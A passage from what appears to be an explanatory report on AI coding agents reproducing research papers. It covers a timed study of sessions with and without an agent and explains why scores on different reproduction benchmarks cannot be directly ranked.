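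In the second experiment, Nadgir and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in Codex. Five team members experienced in reproducing results worked on 20 papers in machine learning and social science. They completed 25 sessions with the agent and 25 without, each limited to three hours. Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent reached the time limit and none with it did.

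In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it did everything after the person started it, so the participants were mostly supervising. The study measured how long the work took but did not check whether the final answers were right, so it can't show that the faster reproductions were as good. The participants also helped run the study and knew when they had the agent, but that alone seems unlikely to have doubled the time.

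The two experiments' results are compatible because they tested systems about two years apart and measured different things. An agent can save people hours on installing software and running scripts without making them better at spotting a miscoded variable.

### Why the scores can't be ranked

GPT-5.3-Codex, run in the Codex scaffold, was tested on three of these benchmarks. It got every answer right for 97.4% of the papers in CORE-Bench v1.1 and 35.8% of those in SocSci-Repro-Bench, and had no complete successes on PRBench. The model and scaffold were nominally the same, so the differences come mainly from the tests. CORE-Bench provides tidy replication packages and SocSci-Repro-Bench provides untidy ones. PRBench provides no code and requires high marks for method and completeness as well as for the numbers, so the results don't show that physics is harder to reproduce than sociology.

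GPT-6-Astra scores 59% on PAPERBENCHX when partial credit counts, but 14% when only full reproductions do. The 59% is therefore not directly comparable with RECLAIM's 27%, which counts only completed papers.

Scores also depend on the age of the models. REPRO-Bench's 36.6% comes from GPT-4o, while SocSci-Repro-Bench's 93.4% comes from Claude Opus 4.6. On CORE-Bench, replacing models of the first generation with those of the second raised scores from about 20% to over 90%, so much of the gap between the two social science benchmarks may come from the models rather than the tasks. In the table at the start of this section, only the PAPERBENCHX result comes from a model as new as GPT-6-Astra or Fable 5.1. The other results predate those models and probably understate what agents can do now.

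Comparisons within one benchmark are safer because the scoring stays the same, and RECLAIM also used one scaffold throughout. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 14 of the 34 RECLAIM papers that came with everything and 4 of the 33 without code, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It reproduced 9 of the 33 papers that lacked only the weights, a drop that could easily be due to chance.
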